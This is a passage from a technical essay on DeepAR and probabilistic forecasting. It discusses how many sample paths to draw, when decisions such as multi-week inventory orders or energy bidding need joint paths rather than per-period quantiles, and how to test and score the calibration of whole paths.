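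High quantiles are much harder to estimate. With 200 paths, the 0.99 quantile depends on the two or three highest values, and the formula above breaks down because its upper limit is greater than 1. An exact binomial calculation gives a true level between 0.964 and 0.997, so a planner who wanted a 1% risk of running out may have a risk anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%.

The usual interval for a probability is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. The textbook *Foundations of Monte Carlo methods and stochastic simulations* (2022) notes that the standard deviation can be estimated from the same draws, so the interval requires no extra sampling. Nixtla's tutorial forecasts airline passengers over twelve months and finds that 35.4% of 500 paths exceed a capacity of 5,800. The standard error is √(0.354 × 0.646 / 500), or 2.1 percentage points, so the model's probability could be anywhere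 from 31% to 40%, and the decimal place in 35.4% is not meaningful. When no path crosses the threshold, the estimated standard error is zero, which is misleading. If none of 200 paths crosses, the probability could still be as high as 1.5%.

More paths reduce only Monte Carlo error, not the error of the model itself. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *PathFM*, their paper on a path generator from Amazon. With a million paths, the shop's overconfident model from the first section would recommend an order of 126 with great precision, but the right order would still be 138.

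### Why benchmarks get by with fewer

A benchmark can use fewer paths than a planner needs because it averages its score over many series and periods, which cancels most of the random error. A planner who orders one product uses one set of paths, so the order quantity carries the full random error of that set.

Small samples also bias the usual CRPS formula. It averages the distance over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself at a distance of zero, so it understates the spread. With N samples, a calibrated model's expected score is 1 + 1/N times what it should be, which makes it 5% too high with 20 samples and 1% too high with 100. The bias penalises spread, so it can favour models whose forecasts are too narrow. Yao and colleagues train with the "fair" CRPS, which leaves out the self-pairs. The four samples in the first section (70, 90, 110 and 130) scored 12.5 against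 a demand of 120, but their fair score is 8.3.

### What the paths cost

DeepAR must draw week 7 before week 8, so the time for a forecast grows with the horizon. But it can draw many paths in parallel. The code in PaddleTS, an open-source forecasting library, loops over the periods and draws a value for every path at each step.

DeepAR needs to process the history only once, because all paths start from the same hidden state. With 52 weeks of history, a horizon of 52 weeks and 200 paths, it updates the hidden state about 10,000 times. Rerunning the history for every path would take about 20,000 updates.

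AWS's *DeepAR Inference Formats* gives a typical time of 300 to 1,000 milliseconds per series for the commercial service, or longer for large models. The service processes the series in a request one at a time and times out after 60 seconds, so a request can hold perhaps 60 to 200 series. At that speed, a single worker would need two to six days to forecast the 535,000 products in Amazon's largest dataset. AWS recommends sending many small requests in parallel. A GPU can process many products at once, which helps explain why the DeepAR paper's run on the same products took under ten hours.

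The usual default is 100 paths, half of what the DeepAR paper used. The commercial service draws 100 in batch jobs unless the user changes the setting, and Nixtla's version of DeepAR has the same default. GluonTS, Amazon's open-source forecasting library, also defaults to 100, according to Business Science's documentation for its R interface. The total number of paths affects accuracy, although that documentation describes the setting as a way to speed up forecasting without affecting accuracy. That description is true of how many paths the network draws at once.

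Changing the number of sample paths requires no retraining. AWS's *DeepAR Hyperparameters* advises increasing it when evaluating high quantiles such as 0.95. By default, the batch service returns only the mean and nine quantiles for each period, from 0.1 to 0.9. This reduces the 100 joint samples to marginal distributions, from which the 0.9 quantile of a total across periods can't be recovered. To get the paths, the user has to request the samples explicitly.

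### Getting more out of the same number of paths

Spreading the random numbers evenly can reduce Monte Carlo error. A computer usually draws a value by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and looking up the u-quantile of the distribution. With 200 independent picks, an average of 20 land above 0.9, but the number often varies between 12 and 28. Stratified sampling divides the range from 0 to 1 into 200 equal slices and picks one number in each, so exactly 20 land above 0.9. For week 7, this reduces the error in the level of the 0.9 quantile from about 0.04 to at most 0.005.

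For later weeks, DeepAR could stratify the numbers again and shuffle them across the paths. The gain would be smaller, because the combinations of values along a path would still be random. Quasi-random sequences go further by choosing points that fill all the dimensions evenly. But each future week adds a dimension, so their advantage tends to fade over long horizons. Yao and colleagues apply stratification to their own generator and report lower error in small sets of paths. Their generator turns random noise into a complete path in one or two network evaluations.

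Skipping the last draw can also make DeepAR's estimates more precise. When a path reaches week 9, the model produces a full distribution for that week, given the path's earlier values. Averaging these distributions over the 200 paths gives a smoother estimate of week 9's marginal distribution than drawing one value from each. *Monte Carlo and Quasi-Monte Carlo Density Estimation via Conditioning* describes this kind of estimator, whose variance is never larger than the ordinary estimator's. In the shop's model, 200 paths then estimate the chance of exceeding the week 9 quantile as precisely as about 2,000 ordinary paths. The method also works for the three-week total, but it helps less because the last draw contributes only 16% of the total's variance.

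### When new observations arrive

At the end of week 7 the shop knows what it actually sold, and every path that assumed something else is out of date. DeepAR can use the new observation without retraining. It runs over the history again with that observation included, which gives a new hidden state, and draws new paths from there. Salinas and colleagues did this for electricity use and road traffic, training one model on the data before the first forecast and reusing it for each later forecast.

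Suppose demand in week 7 turns out to be 80 units. When the model is run again with this value, the 0.9 quantile of total demand in weeks 8 and 9 falls from 253 to 231. Minimize Regret shows how to get a similar answer without rerunning the model, by keeping only the paths that match a given value. That works for a broad condition, such as demand above a certain level. But only about 8 of the shop's 200 paths would have week 7 demand within two units of 80, which is too few to estimate a 0.9 quantile.

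If the product was out of stock in week 7, the network fills the gap with a random draw, as it does in training. When each path has its own draw, the paths start week 8 from different states and the forecast becomes more uncertain.

The weights stay fixed throughout. A new observation gives the network the latest value of the series, but how the network responds to that value was learned from the training data. If a rival opens next door and customers start behaving in ways that don't appear in the training data, the shop has to retrain the model.

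## Which decisions need whole paths?

A newsvendor needs one quantile of one week's demand. Many other decisions depend on a path functional, a quantity computed from a whole path, such as its sum, its maximum or the first time it crosses a threshold. Minimize Regret advises forecasters to ask, before they choose a model, whether their problem concerns one period or several. That is a good first question, but not every problem with several periods needs whole paths. Some decisions that span 24 hours need only an average for each hour.

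### One order for four weeks

Suppose the shop orders every week and deliveries take three weeks. Next week's order will arrive four weeks from now, so the shop's current stock, the goods on their way and today's order must together cover four weeks of demand. *Intertemporal Demand Allocation for Inventory Control in Online Marketplaces* (2026) likewise defines lead-time demand as the sum of demand over the delivery time plus one period.

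Demand in each week follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 30. The mean of the four-week total is 400, however the weeks depend on one another. Its variance is the sum of the four weekly variances plus a covariance for each of the 12 ordered pairs of weeks:

variance of total = 4 × 30² + 12 × ρ × 30²

where ρ is the correlation between any two weeks. If the total is also normal, its 0.95 quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations above 400.

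| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of total | 0.95 quantile of total | Chance that 499 units are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 499 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 556 | 85% |
| 1 | 120 | 597 | 80% |

A shop that assumes independent weeks will stock 499 units and expect to run out one time in twenty. If the correlation is really 0.5, it will run out about one time in seven. Aiming for a 95% chance of not running out makes sense when a missing unit costs 19 times as much as a spare one. If those costs are 19 and 1, stocking 499 units instead of the 556 needed at that correlation raises the expected cost from 196 to 244.

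Adding up the four weekly 0.95 quantiles gives 597 units whatever the correlation between weeks. If the weeks are independent, using this total raises the expected cost from 124 to 197. The correlation can also be negative, for example when customers stock up during a promotion and then stay away. At ρ = −0.2, the shop needs only 462 units.

The relevant correlation is between forecast errors, as when a product keeps selling above its forecast. A Christmas peak that the model predicts doesn't add to this correlation. OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, says that mean forecasts can be added up but prediction intervals can't, because forecast errors can be correlated.

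### Peaks and first crossings

The shop also has to decide how many units its packing room should be able to handle in a week. It wants a 95% chance that demand stays within that capacity in all four weeks. If demand is independent from week to week, it needs a capacity of 167 units. At a correlation of 0.5 it needs 165, and under perfect correlation only 149.

Correlation between weeks therefore has opposite effects on the two decisions. It raises demand in a bad month, so the shop needs more stock. But it reduces the packing capacity needed, because perfectly correlated weeks give demand only one chance to reach an extreme, compared with four for independent weeks. A planner who assumed strong correlation to be safe would hold plenty of stock but build too small a packing room.

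First crossings can be even more sensitive to dependence between days. Suppose a machine's vibration has a 10% chance of being above its safety limit on each of the next seven days. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If vibration stays high or low for the whole week, the chance is 10%. An engineer who books a repair when the risk passes 25% would book one in the first case but not the second, although the daily forecasts are identical. Persistence instead raises the chance of being above the limit on four given days in a row, from 0.01% under independence to 10%.

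### Why accurate weekly forecasts can't settle the question

*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025), a Siemens study of what different forecasts can be used for, proves a general version of this. For any continuous marginal distributions over two or more periods, at least two joint distributions have exactly those marginals but give different probabilities to events that depend on the path.

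The proof uses Sklar's theorem, which splits any joint distribution into its marginals and a copula. The copula describes how the quantile levels of the different periods go together, and the marginals place no restriction on it. Perez-Diaz and colleagues compare two extreme copulas, which we can apply to two of the shop's weeks:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and set week 1's demand to its u-quantile.
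2. For perfect positive dependence, set week 2's demand to its u-quantile as well.
3. For perfect negative dependence, set it to its (1 − u)-quantile instead.

Week 2 has the same marginal distribution in both cases because u and 1 − u are both evenly spread between 0 and 1. But the chance that the two-week total exceeds 250 is 20% under positive dependence and zero under negative dependence, where the total is always 200. So even exactly correct weekly distributions don't determine this probability.

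These two copulas give some path events the same probability. Under either one, there is a 20% chance that both weeks fall outside their own 0.1 to 0.9 quantile ranges. The marginals still don't determine this probability, because it is 4% if the weeks are independent.

The marginals do limit the answer. *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020) studies the highest quantile a sum can have under any dependence when only the marginals are known. In general this worst case has no formula, and perfect correlation doesn't always produce it. For two of the shop's weeks, perfect correlation gives a 0.95 quantile of 299 units. Suppose instead that both weeks have their highest 5% of outcomes together but in reverse order, so that week 1 is at its 0.96 quantile when week 2 is at its 0.99 quantile. The total in those cases is then at least about 318. A stock of 310 units would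 fall short one time in 20, compared with one time in 30 under perfect correlation. *The upper copula capacity* (2026) poses the same worst-case problem for any function of the variables, which would include a peak.

Such limits are often too wide to act on. For our machine, given the marginals alone, the chance of a crossing could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

### Which forecast suffices for which task?

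Besides point and quantile forecasts, Perez-Diaz and colleagues distinguish parametric forecasts, which give a full distribution for each period, and trajectory ensembles, which are sets of sample paths. Paths can be reduced to any of the other types without further assumptions, but producing paths from the other types requires an assumption about dependence between periods. The table gives the simplest type that suffices for each of their six forecasting tasks.

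| Task | Example | Simplest sufficient forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for each period | Furnace temperature, minute by minute | Quantiles |
| Band that holds for the whole horizon | Computer load throughout the next 24 hours | Sample paths |
| Probability of an event over the horizon | A loss of more than 5% over five trading days | Sample paths |
| Threshold crossing and duration | When vibration first passes its safety limit | Sample paths |
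| Total over a window | Demand in a holiday week | Point forecasts of the mean for the expected total, sample paths for its distribution |
| Scenarios for stress tests | Possible passenger loads on a metro | Sample paths |

If demand is independent across four weeks, it has only an 81% chance of staying inside all four weekly 95% intervals, so together they don't form a 95% band for the month. To build a 95% band from sampled paths, we measure each path's deviation from the centre in units of that week's spread, and keep the path's largest deviation in either direction. The band then extends above and below the centre by the 0.95 quantile of these largest deviations, multiplied by each week's spread.

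Bands are also the only case in the lower rows where marginals alone can give a safe answer. If each of the four weekly intervals has a 1.25% chance of missing the actual value, the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%, whatever the dependence between weeks. The resulting band can be wider than necessary. For the shop it is 100 ± 75 units, while ± 59 would be enough under perfect correlation.

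Two details of the study need correcting. Its advice on accuracy measures lists window totals among the tasks that require only marginals. Marginals are enough for the expected total but not for its quantiles, as the shop's 499 and 556 units show. Its survey of more than 50 models also lists DeepAR as parametric, although DeepAR draws whole paths by ancestral sampling, a method that the study's own definition of trajectory ensembles includes.

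The distinction matters because many recent models output only quantiles. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that foundation models of this kind do not specify the dependence across horizons. A later section describes ways to construct paths from their quantiles.

### When an average price is enough

In energy markets, a problem can span many periods and still need very little information from the forecast. Beykirch, Janke and Steinke (2022), in *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets*, asked what type of forecast an operator needs to minimize expected cost. The operator trades in a day-ahead market, where an auction sets the next day's prices, and may have a power plant, a storage unit and its own customers.

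Suppose first that the operator submits a schedule, meaning a fixed volume for each hour, and that its customers' demand is known. Let V(t) be the volume it buys in hour t, negative if it sells, and let π(t) be the uncertain price. Because V(t) is a fixed number, it comes out of the expectation:

E[π(1)V(1) + … + π(24)V(24)] = E[π(1)] × V(1) + … + E[π(24)] × V(24)

Fuel costs, start-up costs and storage limits depend on volumes, not prices, so they are the same in every price scenario. Prices therefore affect a schedule's expected cost only through their hourly means. Two joint price distributions with the same hourly means have the same best schedule, so even a thousand paths drawn from the true distribution would not improve on its 24 hourly means. This includes the case of a battery that buys at night and sells in the evening.

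The mean price is not enough when the operator submits a bidding curve, which states the volume it will trade at each possible price. The volume V(π) then varies with the price π, so the expected revenue E[π × V(π)] depends on the full price distribution. If the plant has no start-up costs, though, the operator needs no price forecast, because the best curve offers power whenever the price exceeds the fuel cost.

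When a plant has start-up costs, the best decision can depend on how prices in different hours are related, even if each hour's price distribution stays the same. Imagine a plant that can run for two hours, with a fuel cost of 50 per hour and a start-up cost of 50. The price in each hour is 30 or 90 with equal probability. If both hours always have the same price, offering power whenever the price is above 50 earns 2 × (90 − 50) − 50 = 30 on half the days and nothing on the others. If the two hours always have different prices, the same offer loses 10 every day, and the operator should stay out of the market.

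Beykirch and colleagues work through the other combinations. In their analysis, uncertain demand means demand minus the operator's own renewable generation.

| What the operator submits | No storage or start-up cost | Plant with start-up cost | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, demand known | Mean prices | Mean prices | Mean prices |
| Schedule, demand uncertain | Mean prices, and the distribution of demand in each hour | Mean prices, and the joint distribution of demand in adjacent hours | Mean prices, and the joint distribution of demand in all hours |
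| Bidding curve, demand known | No forecast | Joint distribution of prices in adjacent hours | Joint distribution of prices in all hours |
| Bidding curve, demand uncertain | Joint distribution of price and demand within each hour | Joint distribution of price and demand in adjacent hours | Joint distribution of price and demand in all hours |

The entry for scheduling a plant with start-up costs under uncertain demand looks too optimistic. An operator who expects a busy evening may keep the plant running through a quiet hour to avoid a second start. That choice involves at least three hours, so pairs of adjacent hours are enough only if the operator sets each hour's output by considering that hour alone.

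Even where theory requires a joint distribution, it may add little. Beykirch and colleagues simulated bidding for a plant over two hours, using forecasts of the mean price, each hour's price distribution, and the joint distribution. Without start-up costs, all three did equally well. As start-up costs became a larger share of total costs, the two probabilistic forecasts earned more than the mean forecast, but the joint forecast clearly beat the hourly distributions only when the correlation between the hours was very strong. The simulation drew its forecasts from the true distribution, and a model that has to learn the dependence from data would gain less.

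### When the trader cares about risk

The argument for mean prices applies when the operator wants the highest average profit. Many traders also want to avoid losses, and the chance of a loss depends on how prices at different hours are correlated. Suppose a battery buys at 4 a.m. at a mean price of 60 and sells at 8 p.m. at a mean of 100, paying 20 in fees. Both prices are normal with standard deviation 20. The expected profit is 20 whatever the correlation. The chance of a loss is 24% if the two prices are independent but only 6% if their correlation is 0.8, because a high price at 4 a.m. then usually comes before a high price at 8 p.m. A trader who accepts at most a 10% chance of loss would make the trade only in the second case.

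Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, tested such a rule on German and Spanish prices from 2022 to 2024. Their trader picks the pair of hours with the highest median profit and stays out if the probability of a loss is too high. One group of methods forecast 99 quantiles for each hour and combined the hours as if they were independent. These methods' 95% intervals for daily profit were too wide, containing 96.4% to 98.4% of outcomes. The best method added whole days of past forecast errors to a point forecast, which kept the dependence between hours. Its intervals contained 94.7% to 95.5% of outcomes.

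The table gives profits as a share of what a trader with perfect foresight would have earned.

| Forecast | Germany, no fee | Germany, fee of €40 per MWh | Spain, no fee | Spain, fee of €40 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast, trade if expected profit is positive | 90.4% | 83.0% | 87.6% | 61.4% |
| Hourly quantiles, treated as independent | 88.6% | 81.0% | 84.7% | 61.6% |
| Whole-day errors | 90.9% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 67.0% |

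Without fees, almost every day is worth trading and the point forecast does about as well as the best probabilistic one, as Beykirch and colleagues' analysis would suggest. With fees, the trader has to recognise which days to avoid, and the whole-day method does best in both countries. Its advantage over the point forecast is probably overstated, because Weron and Maciejowska report each probabilistic method at the loss threshold that was most profitable in the test years. The two probabilistic methods also differ in more than their treatment of dependence.

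To isolate the effect of dependence between hours, Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, built three models of German prices with the same hourly distributions, and therefore the same CRPS of 10.77. One treated the hours as independent, and the others used correlations estimated from past data. In their analysis, a trader who maximises expected profit gains nothing from probabilistic forecasts. They then used each model to plan trades that maximise the average profit on the worst 10% of days.

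Profit should have fallen below the model's 10% quantile on about 10% of days. For a battery that can charge fully in one hour, it did so on 24% of days when the model treated price errors in different hours as independent, and on 19% when it used estimated correlations. For a four-hour battery with two cycles a day, the figures were 22% and 16%. The likely reason is that price errors tend to go the same way across hours, so a model that assumes independence overstates how much trading in many hours reduces risk. Estimated correlations removed a third to a half of the excess, so other errors in the model also mattered.

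### A test for a new decision

Two questions separate most of these cases:

1. Is the goal to minimise an average cost that is a sum over periods, with each term depending on the outcome of only one period?
2. Does the outcome of one period change the position from which the next one starts?

If the first answer is yes and the second is no, marginal distributions are enough, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. If each term is also proportional to the outcome, as with the scheduled battery, means are enough. If either answer differs, the planner should assume that dependence matters.

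The wording of the second question matters because a battery carries energy from one hour to the next, but under a fixed schedule the amount doesn't depend on the price. The shop's unsold stock does depend on how much customers bought. A baker who throws away unsold bread every evening can use a separate quantile for each day, but a grocer who keeps unsold tins can't, since a slow week leaves more tins for the next one. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026), a paper on inventory control, states, "Carryover requires demand laws for the whole horizon." It builds those laws from single periods by assuming that demand in different periods is independent. Marginals are sufficient if that assumption is true.

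A single decision covering several weeks can also pass the test. Suppose the shop drops its requirement of a 95% chance of coping in all four weeks and minimizes expected cost instead. Each unit of packing capacity costs 1 for the four weeks, and each unit of demand above capacity costs 5 in overtime. The total overtime cost is the sum of the weekly costs, so an extra unit of capacity is worth buying as long as the four weekly chances of demand exceeding capacity add up to more than 1/5. The best capacity therefore has a 5% chance of being exceeded each week. That is 149 units, whatever the correlation between weeks. The earlier requirement needed between 149 and 167 units, depending on the correlation.

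When a decision fails the test, the shop could still avoid sampling paths by training a quantile model directly on four-week totals, since each total is a single outcome with its own marginal distribution. This works well if every product has the same delivery time. If spans differ, the model needs a separate output for each, and Minimize Regret quotes a 2018 Amazon paper in which Madeka and colleagues warn that quantiles fitted separately to overlapping spans can contradict one another. For example, the median for four weeks might be below the median for three, which is impossible when demand can't be negative. One set of sampled paths gives consistent quantiles for every span.

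Dependence between products raises the same problem as dependence between weeks. Besher and colleagues recommend joint forecasts for risks that affect a whole network, but DeepAR doesn't provide them because it draws each product's path separately. If a warehouse has 100 products, each with a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, adding up independently drawn paths gives a total with a standard deviation of 300. If the products have a correlation of only 0.1, perhaps because the weather affects them all, the total's standard deviation is about 990.

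## Are DeepAR's paths calibrated, and why do they go wrong?

A shop that orders for four weeks at once uses the total of each sampled path, so its order can be wrong even if DeepAR forecasts each week well. We can check the calibration of sampled paths for one period, for a path functional such as the total, or for the joint distribution.

### Three levels of calibration

Salinas and colleagues check calibration for a single period with a coverage curve. Coverage(p) is the fraction of series whose actual value falls below the model's p-quantile. For a calibrated model, the curve follows the diagonal, where coverage(p) equals p.

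Calibration averaged over forecast steps can hide errors. Suppose the 0.9 quantile covers 97% of outcomes one week ahead and 83% eight weeks ahead. The average is 90%, but the shop will overstock at first and run short too often later. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect for 14 time-series foundation models, which forecast new series without further training. The average gap between stated and actual coverage at the levels 0.1 to 0.9 was 40% larger on average when computed separately for each forecast step than when all steps were pooled.

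Errors in high and low forecasts can also cancel out. On traffic data from Seattle, one of the models had good coverage overall, but when it predicted congestion, 29% of the actual speeds exceeded its 0.9 quantile. A retailer's model could similarly have good coverage over the year and still be overconfident in the weeks before Christmas.

To test a path functional such as the four-week total, we need a collection of past forecasts and their outcomes:

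1. For each forecast, add up the four weeks along every path.
2. Find the share of paths whose total is below the actual total. This share is the probability integral transform (PIT) of the actual total.
3. Plot a histogram of the shares from all the forecasts.

As with single weeks, the histogram is flat if the forecasts are calibrated, U-shaped if they are too narrow, humped if they are too wide and sloped if they are biased. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, point out that almost any function of a path can replace the total. The average of the path tests its level, and the variance along the path tests how much it fluctuates. A planner can therefore test the quantity that the decision depends on.

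The choice of function matters because some produce a flat histogram even when the forecasts are bad. One older method ranks a path by counting how many others lie below it in every period. Over a long horizon, hardly any path lies below another in every period, so nearly all of them tie, and breaking the ties at random makes the histogram flat.

A joint distribution is calibrated if the actual series is statistically indistinguishable from a path sampled from the model. Every function of the path is then calibrated too, including demand in each single week. But a model can be calibrated for the four-week total and not for single weeks. If weekly demand is normal with a mean of 100 units, a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two weeks, the four-week total has a standard deviation of 95. A model with independent weeks and a weekly standard deviation of 47 gives the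 same distribution for the total, but its 0.95 quantile for a single week is 178 units instead of 149.

Calibration is also harder to test for functionals, such as four-week totals, than for single weeks because there are fewer outcomes. One product has 52 weeks of sales in a year but only 13 separate four-week totals, and on average fewer than one of those would exceed a calibrated 0.95 quantile. Researchers therefore pool thousands of products, but this helps less if all the products had the same good or bad year.

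### Scores for whole paths

The energy score extends the CRPS from single values to whole paths. It treats a path as a point in a space with one dimension per week:

ES(F, x) = E‖X − x‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here x is the actual series, X and X′ are two independent paths from the forecast F, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two points. With a finite set of paths, averages replace the expectations.

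The variogram score looks only at the differences between periods. *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016) gives its formula, which for pairs of weeks i < j amounts to

VS(F, x) = Σ w(i, j) × (|x(i) − x(j)|^p − E|X(i) − X(j)|^p)²

The weights w set the importance of each pair, and p is often 0.5. The table shows both scores for the shop's models A and B, with all weights equal to 1. Under model A, slow weeks follow slow weeks, and under model B they alternate with busy ones. Actual demand is 120 units in each of the three weeks. The last row shows model A with 100 units added to every value.

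| Model | Average weekly CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5 | 22.0 | 20 |
| B | 12.5 | 27.9 | 93 |
| A plus 100 units | 67.5 | 116.5 | 20 |

The weekly CRPS can't separate A from B. The variogram score separates them clearly, but it doesn't penalize the last model for forecasting about twice the actual demand, because adding a constant to every week leaves the differences between weeks unchanged. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) explains that for this reason the variogram score is not strictly proper, meaning that some wrong distributions share the best expected score with the true one.

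The energy score is strictly proper in this form, but it changes little when a model gets the dependence wrong. Suppose demand in each of two weeks is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, the correlation between the weeks is 0.5, and a model gets each week's distribution right but treats the weeks as independent. The model's 0.95 quantile for the two-week total covers only 91% of outcomes. Its expected energy score is only 0.9% worse than the true distribution's, while its variogram score is 20% worse. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) found a similar contrast when it repeated the simulations that had led Pinson and Tastu to criticise the energy score in 2013.

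With few outcomes to score, a difference of 1% is too small to distinguish from noise. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) measured how often each score detects a known error. They simulated data, made forecasts with one deliberate mistake, and chose the mistake's size so that the log-likelihood would detect it in 80% of trials with 30 outcomes. When the forecasts left out positive correlations, the energy and variogram scores each detected the mistake in about a quarter of trials and the CRPS in 8% or 9%, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

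In their more realistic test, a manager of solar plants decides which to shut for maintenance and how much power to promise for each hour. A model fitted to real solar data served as the truth. The table shows the profit the manager loses with each type of faulty forecast and the probability that each score detects the fault.

| Fault in the forecast | Profit lost | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
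|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every value 5% too high | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Every value too high by 0.05 | 5.1% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

None of the three scores detects every fault, so a careful evaluation needs at least the CRPS and the variogram score.

DeepAR allows a better test, the log-likelihood of an actual path. This is the sum of the one-step log-likelihoods with the true values fed in, so it needs no sampling. It scores the whole joint distribution, and it detected all three solar faults every time. Salinas and colleagues used the log-likelihood on held-out data to choose the size of their networks, but did not publish it for the finished models.

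### The test on Amazon's products

The DeepAR paper plots coverage curves on ec-sub, a set of 39,700 Amazon products, for a single week and for the total of nine weeks. DeepAR was better calibrated overall than ISSM, Amazon's earlier model.

They then shuffled the samples within each week, assigning the values to paths at random. This leaves every marginal distribution unchanged but destroys the dependence between weeks. The calibration curve for the single week therefore didn't change, but the curve for the nine-week total moved away from the diagonal, and the shuffled forecast had a 10% higher 0.9-risk.

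A correlation of about 0.15 between weeks is enough to produce the shuffled paths' 10% higher 0.9-risk, assuming that the totals are normal, the original paths are right, and every pair of weeks has the same correlation. Under these assumptions, the shuffled total has a standard deviation about a third too small, and its 0.9 quantile covers only 81% of outcomes. Real sales are far from normal, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how the effect of a weak correlation builds up over nine weeks.

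The test shows that DeepAR learned some of the dependence between weeks and that this dependence matters for totals, but not that DeepAR learned the right amount, because a forecast that assumes independence is easy to beat. The evidence for the calibration of the totals is a graph without numerical results. It covers nine weeks of a 52-week forecast and pools best-sellers with products that hardly sell. The test didn't cover the peak or the first crossing.

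The accuracy results on the same products are a reason for caution. The table shows 0.9-risk relative to ISSM, so a value below 1 means DeepAR did better than ISSM. The long span starts three weeks ahead.

| Method | Single weeks, averaged over 33 weeks | Total of the first 8 weeks | Total of the long span |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Network with normal distribution | 0.67 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
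| Network without scaling or weighted sampling | 0.78 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.74 | 1.38 | 1.45 |

Every other method beats ISSM on single weeks but loses to it on the long total. The network with a normal distribution has a third less risk than ISSM for single weeks but twice as much for the long total. So good weekly quantiles don't guarantee good totals, even when the totals come from sampled paths. Part of the decline isn't due to dependence between weeks, since DeepAR's median forecasts also get worse relative to ISSM over the long span. But ISSM's drifting level makes a high week likely to be followed by others, and the other methods may have understated that persistence.

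In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the shuffling test on forecasts from three foundation models across 14 tasks. They kept the sampled values for each period fixed and changed only how those values were assigned to paths. Making neighbouring periods move together improved the variogram score across time by 22% and the energy score by less than 3%, compared with random assignment. Dependence between periods therefore matters beyond Amazon's products, although the study did not test DeepAR or measure decisions.

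Outside Amazon, tests of DeepAR on sales data evaluate forecasts only for individual days. In *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*, Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020) forecast the daily sales of 6,032 online shops seven days ahead, trying 72 settings for each model. They were worried about point accuracy, because a simple feed-forward network had a root mean squared error of 72.2 against DeepAR's 76.7. That gap is small compared with the variation across the ten test periods, which had standard deviations of 13 and 18. DeepAR had the lowest average pinball loss at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of the four probabilistic models, with 0.132 against 0.152 for the next best.

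That is a good sign for DeepAR's daily quantiles but weak evidence of calibration, because the pinball loss also rewards accuracy and sharpness. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), for example, the classical ARIMA model had a lower pinball loss on blood glucose data than all five foundation models, yet its average gap between stated and actual coverage was 0.14, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the foundation models.

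### How small errors grow along a path

DeepAR trains on true previous values (teacher forcing) but forecasts from its own samples. This does no harm if the network has learned every one-step distribution perfectly, but real networks are slightly wrong at each step, and the errors carry forward along the path.

An example with one coefficient shows the size of the effect. Suppose a series follows

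z(t) = 0.9 × z(t − 1) + ε(t)

where ε(t) is normal noise with standard deviation 1, and a fitted model has the coefficient 0.8 instead. Both start at the long-run mean of zero. After h steps, the variance of z under a coefficient φ is

1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2(h − 1)) = (1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

| Steps ahead | True standard deviation | Model's standard deviation | Actual coverage of the model's 90% interval |
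|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 88% |
| 5 | 1.85 | 1.57 | 84% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.66 | 80% |
| 20 | 2.28 | 1.67 | 77% |

A planner who stocks to the model's 0.95 quantile ten steps ahead will run out one time in ten instead of the intended one in twenty. The 90% interval for the total of the ten steps contains the actual total 79% of the time. If the series begins at 5, a little over two standard deviations above its mean, the model's forecasts return to the mean too quickly, and coverage at the tenth step falls to 73%.

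Tests of one-step coverage would miss this problem. Training would also fit the noise, and with the coefficient stuck at 0.8 it would settle on a standard deviation of about 1.03. One-step intervals would then have exactly the right coverage over the long run, while coverage at the tenth step would rise only to 81%. However, one-step PIT values are independent across periods under a correct model, and here successive forecast errors have a correlation of 0.14, which a couple of hundred observations would be enough to detect. DeepAR users can run this check by feeding in the true history and recording the PIT value at each step.

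A model can also overestimate persistence, which makes its intervals too wide. If the true coefficient is 0.9 and the fitted one is 0.95, the 90% interval covers 95% of outcomes at the tenth step. But underestimating persistence is more likely when histories are short. With a true coefficient of 0.9, a standard estimate from 52 observations is about 0.07 too low on average. DeepAR learns from many series at once, which reduces random error, but each of its training windows is still short.

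Scheduled sampling tries to make training more like forecasting by replacing some of the true previous values with samples from the model, and more of them as training proceeds. Salinas and colleagues tried variants of it in preliminary experiments and found that it slowed training without significantly improving accuracy. They also reported no harm from teacher forcing in forecasting, although it is a serious problem in language tasks. They gave no figures and did not mention the calibration of totals.

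There is a good reason to doubt that scheduled sampling would have helped. Suppose the true value last week was 80 and this week's is 90, but the network received a sample of 120 for last week. Training then teaches it that 90 follows 120. In the example above, replace half of the previous values with one-step samples, and let the model see only the value it receives. Even if the samples come from the true process, the best-fitting coefficient is

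½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9³ = 0.81

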